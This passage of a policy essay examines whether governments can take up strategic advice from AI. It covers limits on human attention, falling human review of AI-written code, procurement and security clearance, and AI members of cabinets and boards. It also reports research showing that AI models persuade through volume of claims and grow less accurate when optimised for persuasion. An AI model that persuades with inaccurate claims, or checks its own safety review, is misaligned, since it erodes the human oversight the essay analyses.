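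A government can save time during a crisis by deciding beforehand what it will do. For example, ministers could agree to close certain laboratories if an evaluation finds that an AI model can design a dangerous virus. When the result arrives, they only need to confirm that it meets the condition. This works best for dangers that people can describe in advance, but an intelligence explosion would probably bring some that nobody had thought of. Ministers may also be reluctant to commit to a painful step years before they know whether they will have to take it.

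The cabinet could combine these methods. If it delegated 60 of the 80 questions and had settled 12 in advance, it would again have 8 left. A cabinet could therefore handle a large increase in questions, as long as it had organised the work beforehand.

### When software companies produced more code than people could review

Programmers had to deal with a sudden increase in AI output before governments did. At most software companies, a colleague must approve each change a developer makes to the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the work of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that developers should use AI to double the number of changes they made within a year.

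The company reached its target after ten months. Active developers averaged 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Total changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of changes that received | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with written comments by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

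Individual reviewers did handle more changes, but mostly by approving them without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. This suggests that careful review has a limit that is hard to raise, although a reviewer can read a change closely and have nothing to say about it.

The loss of human review did no obvious harm. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. The researchers warn that these measures miss defects nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. But the automated reviewers may also have checked the code well. If so, the company was right to save its employees' time, and a government might be right to do the same with routine advice.

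*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found less human review at other organisations too. In public code from 224 organisations that work on AI, people reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor submitted. The review rate was below 30 per cent for contributors who ran fleets of AI agents. Their rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI explains at most part of the low rate.

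Faster coding has also increased the number of finished products by less than one might expect. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Those who had adopted every type of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, saved 180 per cent more batches of code and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but released only 30 per cent more software.

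Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If the same elasticity applied to AI analysis and human attention, and the two started out equally important to a result, doubling the analysis alone would yield 21 per cent more results, and unlimited analysis only 26 per cent more.

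People's attention may also limit how much new products are used after release. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces in the study, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. Either the additional apps were poor, or people had not found them yet, and the data can't show which. A government with a pile of unread AI proposals would likewise not know whether it was missing anything valuable.

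### How similar is a government?

In both settings, AI can produce work faster than the people responsible can check it. The company's experience suggests that people can keep approving work just as quickly while checking it less carefully, and that nobody will notice this from the headline figures. The company recorded success because its target counted changes. A ministry that counted how many AI recommendations it had processed could make the same mistake.

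But a company can expand code review more easily than a government can expand its cabinet's capacity. The company increased its number of reviewers by half in about a year, whereas a country can't appoint more prime ministers. Programmers can also run automatic tests before they release a change and often undo it afterwards, but governments can rarely do either with strategic decisions. Even if less human review did little harm at the company, this is weak evidence that ministers could safely reduce their own review.

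In some ways, a government's task is easier than the software company's. A cabinet makes far fewer decisions and can postpone a proposal until next year. A government also doesn't have to ask for twice as much work, as the company deliberately did. It can ask its AI adviser for one good recommendation instead of fifty, though it has less control over how many crises arrive.

The sizes of these effects probably won't carry over. Demirer and colleagues caution that software is the most advanced use of generative AI and that their estimates may not apply elsewhere. Both studies also end in the first half of 2026, and better models may write code that needs less checking. The general pattern is more likely to hold, because it only requires AI output to grow faster than the time people have.

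### Can AI summaries help?

Leaders could have AI read everything and tell them what matters. Under Simon's test, any such system saves attention only if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks". Suppose a minister's office receives 20 reports a week of 100 pages each. Two-page summaries reduce the reading from 2,000 pages to 40. But if AI makes reports so easy to produce that 1,000 arrive every week, the summaries alone come to 2,000 pages, and the AI has to leave most reports out altogether.

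An AI could improve on what leaders do now by continuously tracking hundreds of indicators, including those on subjects the cabinet last discussed two years ago, and warning leaders while a small correction would still be enough. Governments might then make abrupt policy changes less often.

To choose ten items for the cabinet, however, the AI has to compare very different problems, such as a slight rise in the risk of war and a large rise in hospital waiting times. Data alone cannot settle which matters more, because that depends on what the government values. Jones and Baumgartner write that "paying attention to problems prioritizes them". An AI that controls what ministers see therefore makes part of their decision, even if it is honest and ministers decide freely among the items it lists.

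Leaders have always relied on others to choose much of what they read. Private secretaries and chiefs of staff decide which papers reach a minister, and these staff read only a fraction of what an AI could. Replacing them with AI might therefore mean that fewer important papers are overlooked. But different offices tend to overlook different things, so one may catch what another has missed. If every department relied on the same AI, a warning that it ranked too low could fail to reach any minister.

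Ministers could keep more control by telling the AI how to rank problems and by having staff check what it leaves out. Staff might, for example, read 50 randomly chosen omitted items a week. If 5 per cent of omitted items deserved the cabinet's attention, staff would find at least one of these in 92 per cent of weeks, which would quickly expose an AI that ranked problems badly in general. If only one in 1,000 did, they would find one in about 5 per cent of weeks, so the checks would be much less useful for catching a single vital warning. A government could reduce the risk of missing such a warning by allowing a few senior people, such as the chief scientific adviser, to put an item before ministers however low the AI had ranked it.

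## Which rules and routines stand between AI advice and a decision?

After a warning reaches a minister, the government still has to follow its procedures before anyone acts on it. Suppose an AI adviser recommends banning the export of machines that make DNA to order, because a hostile state may be using them to develop a biological weapon. The government must already have bought the AI system and cleared it to read secret intelligence. Officials then have to ask the question, record the answer, consult other departments, check the law and get a signature from someone with the authority to impose the ban.

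A government buys an AI system and clears it for use once, and can then ask it thousands of questions, but later steps such as consultation recur with every decision. A slow purchase therefore leaves officials with no AI adviser or an outdated one, while slow consultation delays each piece of advice they receive.

### Buying the system

Procurement rules are meant to get value for money and stop officials from giving contracts to their friends. Under the UK's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, a department generally has to wait eight working days between announcing the winner of a contract and signing it, so that losing bidders can object. In the United States, a losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which has up to 100 days to rule, and the contract is usually on hold in the meantime.

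Finding the money can take longer than choosing the supplier. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) points out that American agencies start preparing their budgets a year and a half before the financial year begins, so they have to guess what AI will be able to do by then. A central fund for new technology is quicker, and gave the State Department $18.2 million to use generative AI in diplomacy. But applicants have to write detailed multi-year plans, and the fund generally expects repayment.

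A government can also lose an AI supplier for reasons unrelated to the quality of the AI's advice. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over issues including surveillance and autonomous weapons. It had never before given an American company that label.

### Clearing it for secret material

Security checks are meant to stop an AI system from leaking what officials tell it. In the United States, a cloud service normally has to pass a programme called FedRAMP, which requires most of the evidence before the service goes into use. The agency using the system also has to assess its security and grant it an authority to operate, and a major change usually requires another assessment. These rules suited software that changed slowly, but AI developers release new models every few months.

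Brookings took these complaints from responses to a White House request for information about regulations that hinder AI. People who answer such a request are likely to have complaints, and their answers don't measure how many months each rule adds. However, the government has accepted part of the criticism and is trying out a faster version of FedRAMP.

FedRAMP covers only unclassified information. To read intelligence about the hostile state, the AI would have to run on a separate, classified network. Microsoft made GPT-4 available on an isolated network for American intelligence agencies in May 2024, about 14 months after OpenAI released the model to the public. The agencies still had to test and accredit it. The delay has probably shrunk. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon to bring the most advanced models to soldiers and intelligence analysts faster.

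Such delays can lower the quality of advice by keeping officials on older models. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer releases a better model every four months and clearance takes nine. If security staff can work on every new model at once, the newest model available to officials is always 9 to 13 months old, while the public has one that is at most 4 months old. If staff can clear only one model at a time, officials use each model until the next is cleared, by which time the older one is 18 to 22 months old.

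AI can improve a lot in that time. On Metaculus, the best forecasting bots nearly caught up with professional forecasters in the year to spring 2026. Officials using a year-old model might conclude that AI gives poor advice, even when the current model would have given them good advice.

### Putting the question and keeping a record

Secrecy also limits what officials can ask. The question about DNA machines would itself reveal what the government suspects, and intelligence agencies share such information only with people who need to know it. The trade ministry's AI may therefore lack access to the intelligence that makes the ban urgent. Giving one system access to everything would produce better advice, but a spy who broke into it could steal everything at once.

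If the AI's answer depends on facts nobody has collected, officials may want to survey the companies that make the machines. In the United States, the Paperwork Reduction Act requires approval for many such surveys, to protect people from pointless forms. Approval can take six to nine months, according to Brookings.

Governments keep records so that courts, auditors and voters can later find out why someone made a decision. The UK's Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask for information a department holds, and the department normally has 20 working days to reply. In March 2025 New Scientist magazine used the Act to obtain conversations between ChatGPT and Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI.

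Saving a conversation is easy, but ministers may avoid asking a question that makes them look ignorant or disloyal to their own policy if the conversation could be published. The Act has exemptions for policy-making and national security, but a minister can't always be sure they will apply. A useful record should also name the model version and list the documents the model could read, because developers retire old models and an inquiry five years later may be unable to ask the same model the question again.

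The reason an agency records for a decision has to be the real one. In 2019 the US Supreme Court blocked a plan to add a citizenship question to the census because the official reason appeared contrived. An agency that followed an AI's advice but recorded a different reason could have its decision blocked on the same grounds.

### Consulting other departments and lawyers

Other departments may know things the AI does not. The health ministry might know that an allied country's hospitals depend on the machines, and the foreign ministry might be about to sign an agreement that the ban would break. Consultation also has a constitutional purpose in the UK, where all ministers have to defend the government's decisions in public. They therefore get a chance to object first, often by letter.

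When an American company applies for a licence to export sensitive goods, other departments normally have 30 days to comment, and officials have to settle the application or refer it to the President within 90. A decision to ban a whole class of machines could take longer because it affects more people, and it also has to wait for the slowest department to reply. If five departments each have an independent 80 per cent chance of replying within a week, there is only a 33 per cent chance that all five will.

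Lawyers then check whether the government has the legal power to do what it wants. The UK's Ministerial Code requires ministers to consult the government's chief legal advisers in good time before committing to critical decisions that raise legal questions. In the United States, draft executive orders normally go to the Attorney General for review. An AI might recommend a ban that would prevent an attack but that no minister has the power to impose.

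The law often allows faster procedures in urgent cases. American officials can introduce export controls without the public consultation that most regulations require, and British departments can award a contract without competition in an emergency. A government that complains about slow procedure may therefore not be using the faster procedures it already has.

### A named person takes responsibility

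A person has to approve the final decision. In the UK, the most senior civil servant in a department answers personally to Parliament for its spending. If a minister wants to spend money in a way this official thinks is poor value or unworkable, the official can ask for a written instruction to proceed, which the department normally publishes. The procedure makes it clear that the minister chose to go ahead.

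AI makes this harder because people may be unable to explain how it reached its conclusion. Brookings contrasts AI with an ordinary database, where administrators can trace an unexpected result step by step. A minister who signs an AI's recommendation is legally responsible for it even if no one can explain it.

The minister also has to make a real decision. In a 1970 case about a gravel pit, the High Court in London overturned a housing minister's refusal of planning permission because the minister had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. A minister who made it a rule always to follow an AI would risk the same result. So for some decisions, it may not be legal to save time by following trusted advice without judging it.

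Few rules set a deadline for this last step, so it can take a minute or a year. In March 2020 the UK government acted within three days of the Imperial College study, but that autumn it began a lockdown 45 days after SAGE's advice. The rules were much the same both times, so they don't explain the difference. Leaders who are determined to act can usually get through consultation and legal review in days, while a pending consultation gives undecided leaders a respectable reason to wait.

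Determined leaders can do less to speed up the purchase and clearance of an AI system. A prime minister can order officials to skip a tender, but a security team would still normally need months to find the system's flaws. A government that waits for a crisis before clearing an AI adviser will probably have to manage without one or accept the risk of a leak.

### What governments use AI for

By Brookings' count, 41 American federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, 69 per cent more than in 2024 and about five times the 710 reported in 2023. Part of the increase comes from clearer instructions about what to report. Agencies also count differently, and some listed statistical programming languages as separate uses of AI.

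Five large agencies accounted for over half of the uses, and the 11 small agencies that took part contributed only 60 between them. Among uses with a stated stage, nearly 60 per cent were still in a pilot or earlier. The most common purposes Brookings identifies at several agencies are very different from strategic advice.

| Agency | Purpose | Uses reported for 2025 | Share of the agency's uses |
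|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | Law enforcement | 170 | 54% |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Health and medical services | 166 | 45% |
| Department of Health and Human Services | Health and medical services | 89 | 20% |
| Department of Homeland Security | Law enforcement | 86 | 36% |
| Social Security Administration | Services and benefits | 17 | 52% |

The figures are a poor measure of how often officials ask AI for strategic advice, because the Defense Department and some intelligence agencies don't have to report their uses, and no agency has to report uses that concern national security. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude to help with the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The department would not have to list such a use in a public inventory, and helping with an operation is different from advising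 a president on whether to order one.

A change in the reporting rules may also hide some advice outside national security. In 2024, agencies had to give extra information about AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting people's rights or safety. Since 2025, they have had to give it only when AI is "the principal basis" for an outcome. An AI recommendation that an official weighs against other evidence could meet the 2024 test but not the 2025 one. Brookings found 32 uses that lost the label requiring extra reporting, including a system that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first.

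British evidence is older and more limited. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, surveyed 87 government bodies in autumn 2023. It found that 37 per cent had deployed AI, typically in one or two ways, and 70 per cent were piloting or planning uses. In late 2024, 20,000 civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months. They used it for routine work such as drafting documents and summarising meetings, and estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day on average.

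Routine use could still prepare a government to use strategic advice from AI. It gives officials practice with AI, and a system that has passed security checks for summarising documents may need fewer new checks before it can analyse policy. But AI can save every official in a department half an hour a day even if no one asks it what the department's goals should be.

### What national security practitioners report

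The people closest to strategic decisions seldom appear in adoption figures, but some answered a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 111 practitioners and experts, 87 per cent of whom were serving or had served in the US government. Those with government experience had a median of ten years. The group included retired generals, former under secretaries and former senior directors of the National Security Council.

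Respondents most often said that the country's defences against threats from AI lacked speed of response (59 per cent), legal and regulatory frameworks (48 per cent), and coordination between government and companies (38 per cent). These answers concern how fast the government can react to an attack, so they are only indirect evidence of how fast it could act on advice. An institution that is slow at one is probably slow at the other, since both need decisions from the same people.

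The remarks about expertise were answers to an open question about the biggest gap in the national security community's understanding of AI. One respondent wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Some mentioned a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials," which they said left the government dependent on companies' claims about their own products. Others said the government could not independently test AI systems before using them for critical work.

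Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give no percentages for these views, so a few forceful people may have made many of the remarks. Respondents were also asked to name a gap, so they had little reason to mention what officials understand well. But the complaints fit the theory of absorptive capacity. Officials who can't test a system themselves have to rely on the seller's claims about what it can do, however good the system is.

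Another open-ended question was about what would hold back the armed forces' use of AI. In roughly a quarter of the answers, respondents blamed slow, outdated procurement. Some respondents thought the underlying problem was "a culture that confuses caution with control", in which officials suffer for a failed project but not for one they never started. If they are right, simpler purchasing rules would help less than reformers hope, because cautious officials would find other reasons to wait.

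The respondents are not a representative sample of American officials. The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others and paid $150 for each completed survey. People who worry about AI were probably more likely to take part. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, has published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

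The survey's timing may also have affected the answers. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mauro (2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that the survey opened just after Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model and closed just before news that an OpenAI agent had broken into another company's systems. Answers given in August might have been more cautious.

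Even so, when asked about the risks of AI in the armed forces, 62 per cent of this group included in their top three the danger that AI would speed up operations beyond what human commanders can control. Wanting the government to buy AI faster is consistent with wanting it to decide on the use of force no faster than it does now.

### AI systems with a formal seat

A few governments have tried to get AI advice to leaders more directly by giving an AI system a role in the bodies where they make decisions. The most ambitious plan is in the United Arab Emirates. In June 2025 its prime minister announced that, from January 2026, a National Artificial Intelligence System would be an advisory member of the cabinet, a ministerial council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus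 on foreign trade*, the system would analyse decisions as members made them and give technical advice.

The system has no announced vote, so its power depends on whether ministers listen. Middle East AI News' *AI advisors for all UAE government* reported that the cabinet had already tried it successfully, and Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes it as a member of the boards. Neither gives an example of advice it provided or a decision it changed. The government renamed the ministerial council the AI and Development Council in April 2026. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council* explains that the council reviews proposed policies and laws for the cabinet and supervises the spread of AI across federal work. An adviser in that position could have a lot of influence, but the system's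 title doesn't show that it does.

Albania's AI system, Diella, began as a chatbot in January 2025. In September, Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported that Prime Minister Edi Rama had presented it as a cabinet member in charge of public procurement, promising tenders "100 percent free from corruption". The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so a human remained accountable.

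McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* describes a plan in which Diella, Albania's AI minister, helps draft tender requirements, sets price limits and checks bidders' documents, while a human expert reviews its recommendations at every stage. This is administrative work, not strategic advice. In August 2026, almost a year after the announcement, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* reported that the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

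By then prosecutors had accused senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders and taking bribes. Diella's own development was not among the tenders under investigation, and none of the accused had been indicted. Still, the case shows that using an AI that can't take bribes doesn't rule out corruption, because the people who choose its instructions and data can still be bribed.

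Kazakhstan went furthest, at least formally, in giving AI a role in decisions. On 26 September 2025, an AI system called SKAI became a board member of the country's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) announced that SKAI had voting rights. The prime minister chairs the board, which makes strategic decisions because the fund owns much of Kazakhstan's oil, mining and railway industry.

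At SKAI's first meeting, the system presented figures on how much the fund's companies had bought from Kazakh producers. Purchases had risen by 75 per cent in a year, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). A person could have produced the same figure with a spreadsheet. Recommendations would be much more useful, and SKAI, which has access to the board's documents since 2008, can supposedly make one on every agenda item.

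The attendance table in Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* shows that SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held in 2025 after its election. Attendance figures don't show how SKAI voted or whether it changed anyone's mind. The board decides by simple majority and had eight members at the end of the year, so one vote would change the result only when the others were almost evenly divided.

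SKAI's vote on Samruk-Kazyna's board may not be valid. Ospanov (2025), a lawyer, points out in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* that under Kazakh company law "a member of the board of directors may only be a natural person". Directors also can't delegate their duties, yet somebody has to upload SKAI's documents and sign its ballots. The delegation problem affects most of the board's work, because 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 were by absentee ballot. Ospanov advised investors to ask for written promises of compensation in case a court cancels a decision SKAI took part in.

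When minority shareholders raised the matter, the fund replied that a special law lets its owner, the government, elect the board. Ospanov answers that this law covers who chooses the directors but not who can be one. A challenge is unlikely in practice, because only a shareholder, or a director who opposed or missed a decision, can bring one, and the government is the only shareholder.

Later documents describe SKAI more modestly. The fund had told the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director, but Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists four independent directors, all human. A draft share prospectus for the national railway, HKEX's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, calls SKAI an additional member "on a pilot basis". IT specialists who spoke to the news site Fergana called the appointment "a publicity stunt".

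If an AI has a seat on a board, nobody has to decide whether to ask for its opinion. American analysts had nothing to prompt them to consult crowd forecasts, and hardly used them. But the other board members may still not read or understand the AI's advice. A better sign of progress would be a published decision explaining what the AI recommended and why the board agreed or disagreed.

### When a slow procedure is worth its cost

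The same steps delay both good and bad advice. Some respondents to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warned that removing oversight by military lawyers and inspectors general could be "deeply catastrophic". The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy takes the opposite view, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Which of them is right depends on the decision. A review is worth its delay if

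q × d × H > c × t

Here q is the chance that a proposal has a serious flaw, d is the chance that the review catches it, H is the harm the flaw would do, c is the cost of each week of delay, and t is the length of the review in weeks. The table uses invented figures, in millions of pounds.

| Case | q | d | H | c | t | Net benefit of the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 10% | 50% | 2,000 | 10 | 2 weeks | +80 |
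| Events move ten times faster | 10% | 50% | 2,000 | 100 | 2 weeks | −100 |
| The same, with a hurried review | 10% | 25% | 2,000 | 100 | 2 days | +21 |
| Ordinary times, much better adviser | 1% | 50% | 2,000 | 10 | 2 weeks | −10 |
| Much better adviser, far greater harm | 1% | 50% | 20,000 | 10 | 2 weeks | +80 |

When events speed up, a two-week review can do more harm than good, but a two-day review may still be worthwhile even if it catches only half as many flaws. Review is also less valuable when the adviser is better, unless a mistake would do serious harm. Mistakes in strategic decisions often would, and a government can rarely be sure that an adviser is wrong only 1 per cent of the time.

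The formula also treats every flaw as a mistake about consequences. Lawyers and parliaments check whether a government has the right to act, and that check is still necessary when an adviser predicts consequences perfectly. A ban on DNA machines might work exactly as the AI predicts and still take a company's property without compensation.

Past failures support keeping such checks, but also show that having formal checks isn't enough. Brookings mentions automated systems in the Netherlands and Australia that caused great hardship. Australia's system, Robodebt, demanded money from benefit claimants based on their average income over a year, which was unlawful. Government lawyers reviewed the plan in 2014, before it began, and warned that it would need a change in the law, but officials went ahead anyway.

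American agencies are supposed to test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. Brookings found that agencies had left out some of the required information about these safeguards for more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses in operation in 2025. Some agencies may have had the safeguards and failed to report them, but if many lacked them, the rules added work without providing much protection.

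Governments can sometimes act first and review afterwards. In 2020, ministers in England used a law that let Covid restrictions take effect at once but made them lapse after 28 days unless Parliament approved them. A ban on exporting machines could work the same way, with lawyers and other departments examining the AI's reasoning while the ban was in force. For irreversible decisions, such as a military strike, any review has to come first.

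## Will capable AI advisers overcome these obstacles themselves?

Some people expect institutions to adopt AI advice without separate efforts to encourage it, because an AI good enough to give excellent strategic advice should also be good at getting people to use it. For example, an AI that recommended a ban on exporting DNA machines could also do much of the work of getting the ban approved. It could find the emergency power that lets ministers act at once, draft the order, and write to each department about its likely objections. If ministers had doubts, it could answer their questions for as long as they liked.

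They can say something similar about most of the other obstacles. AI could teach officials enough to judge its advice, and earn their trust through a public record of forecasts. Governments that still ignored it would make worse decisions than their rivals and would eventually have to copy them.

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber describes what capable AI advisers might achieve if people trusted them, and if the advisers deserved this trust and all shared reliable methods for finding out what is true. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion were dangerous, they would warn everyone against it. People would know that others were getting the same sound advice, which could turn many private worries into open opposition. Governments would better understand their rivals' incentives, including the temptation to sabotage each other's AI projects, and their advisers could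 suggest ways to verify an agreement.

This argument starts from advisers that people already trust with good reason and shows what could follow, so it assumes the uptake it would need to explain. Goldhaber acknowledges that it may be too hard to check whether the advice is wise, and that building trustworthy advisers may take much longer than building smarter ones. Advisers that use the same methods would also tend to make the same mistakes.

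### Teaching and paperwork

An AI tutor could raise officials' absorptive capacity, the γ in Cohen and Levinthal's equation, but officials have little time for lessons. Suppose a minister can study for two hours a week and needs 40 hours to learn a subject well enough to judge advice on it. A tutor that doubled the minister's learning speed would cut the time needed from 20 weeks to ten, but in autumn 2020 a delay of just over six weeks was already too long. Civil servants have more time to learn, so teaching them would probably help more, as long as they could then get the minister to listen.

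AI could do more about the lack of staff. An AI agent could have written, addressed and sent the new letters that American cities tested successfully and then dropped. But city officials most wanted priority from decision-makers, and an agent can't send anything until someone with authority wants it sent.

There is a similar limit to how much an AI can speed up procedures. An AI could assemble the evidence for its own security clearance in an hour, which might save months of preparation, but the security team would still have to check it. If the team let the AI do the checking too, the review would be faster but would no longer protect against the AI's mistakes.

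### Persuasion without understanding

An AI adviser might not need to teach ministers much if it could persuade them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested what makes AI persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults rate their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, before and after discussing political issues with one of 19 AI models. In each conversation, the model used one of eight strategies.

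Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than that instruction, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far people moved, with each additional claim associated with about 0.3 points of movement.

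Most of the claims were accurate (81 per cent), but the most persuasive models became less accurate when they tried to supply more facts.

| Model | Accurate claims when told to supply facts | Accurate claims with other strategies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model optimised for persuasion in every way they tested would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. But the persuasion doesn't seem to have come from the false claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims without becoming measurably more persuasive. An honest adviser could therefore be very persuasive by making many true claims, and people might accept its advice because of how much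 it said, without understanding the reasons.

Researchers had disagreed about whether AI was more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies and concluded that AI could match humans, depending heavily on how people used it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reported later experiments with much better human persuaders. It compared AI with several groups, including debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

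| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294-word replies in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero.

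Participants were very poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A minister who feels much better informed after a long conversation may therefore be no better at judging the advice. Similarly, extra information changed the Israeli soldiers' preferences without necessarily improving their decisions.

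Ministers may be harder to persuade than members of the public who discuss a policy for 14 minutes with nothing at stake. But expertise alone might not protect them much, because the AI's lead over human persuaders was still 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

Persuasion also wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Many reforms take longer than that to carry out, so an adviser might have to persuade the same minister several times.

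Persuasion can lead people to act as well as agree, at least when acting costs them little. Participants in the last experiment could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. The AI adviser that Maier and colleagues tested did not increase donations, although people trusted it. The two experiments used different sums and charities, but they also gave the AI different instructions, and the one in the Save the Children experiment was instructed to raise money. An adviser that pushes for its recommendation may prompt more action than one that only informs.

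Whether a government should want such an adviser depends on how bad its mistakes would be. Suppose the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, and its persuasiveness leads ministers to accept 90 per cent of its advice instead of 50 per cent, whether or not the advice is right. Out of every 100 recommendations, ministers would accept 36 more good ones and 4 more bad ones. That is an improvement unless the harm from a bad recommendation is more than nine times the benefit of a good one. Persuasion would be useful for most routine reforms but could be disastrous for decisions about war.

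### Pressure from rivals

Competition might make governments use AI advice even if nobody persuades them to. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect this to happen to companies. They argue that firms that keep strict human oversight will lose business to firms that let AI make faster and better decisions, and that people who give in to this pressure will eventually replace those who resist it.

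Competition is a good reason to expect governments to adopt AI, but a weaker reason to expect them to use it well. It improves judgement only if bad judgement leads to visible failure, and the results of strategic decisions can take years to appear. In the meantime, a government can see that a rival is using AI, but not whether the rival has learned which advice to reject. If it hurries to catch up, it may skip the tests that would have shown it which advice to reject.

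Honest advice might even intensify a race. In a follow-up, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, Goldhaber warns that some groups may listen to cautious advisers while others race ahead, which would turn a "stag hunt" into a "prisoner's dilemma". In a stag hunt, each side does best by cooperating if the other side cooperates, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. The table gives invented payoffs for a state that can either race to build superintelligence or hold back.

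| Outcome for the state | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 4 | 4 |
| It races and the other holds back | 3 | 5 |
| Both states race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and the other races | 0 | 0 |

Let q be the probability that the other state holds back. Holding back is worth 4q on average. In the stag hunt, racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so a state should hold back if q is more than two-thirds. If both sides knew they had the same honest adviser, and this raised each one's estimate of q from 50 to 80 per cent, both would hold back, so Goldhaber's hope is realistic in this case.

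In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other side holds back with probability q, racing is worth 5q + 2(1 − q) and holding back is worth 4q. Racing is worth more whatever q is, and a competent and honest adviser would have to tell each government that. The adviser could still help by designing inspections and penalties that reduced the payoff from racing alone from 5 to 3, which would turn the situation back into a stag hunt. But both governments would have to accept the inspections, which again depends on uptake.

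### When the minister also asks an AI

Human advisers may respond to AI advice by changing their own. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model an adviser, such as a ministry official, whose minister may also consult a personal AI assistant. The minister wants to estimate a number and starts with a guess, μ₀. The official recommends S_A. With probability p, the minister also asks the AI, which recommends S_P. The minister then takes a weighted average:

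without the AI: D = (μ₀ + r_A·S_A) / (1 + r_A)

with the AI: D = (μ₀ + r_A·S_A + r_P·S_P) / (1 + r_A + r_P)

Here r_A and r_P measure how much the minister trusts the official and the AI, compared with the initial guess. The official wants the minister's final estimate, D, to be as close as possible to a target, r. This may be what the official believes to be true or what suits the ministry. The official can predict the AI's answer by asking the same model, but doesn't know whether the minister will ask. The official's best recommendation is

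S_A = r + (r − μ₀) / r_A + Δ·(r − S_P)

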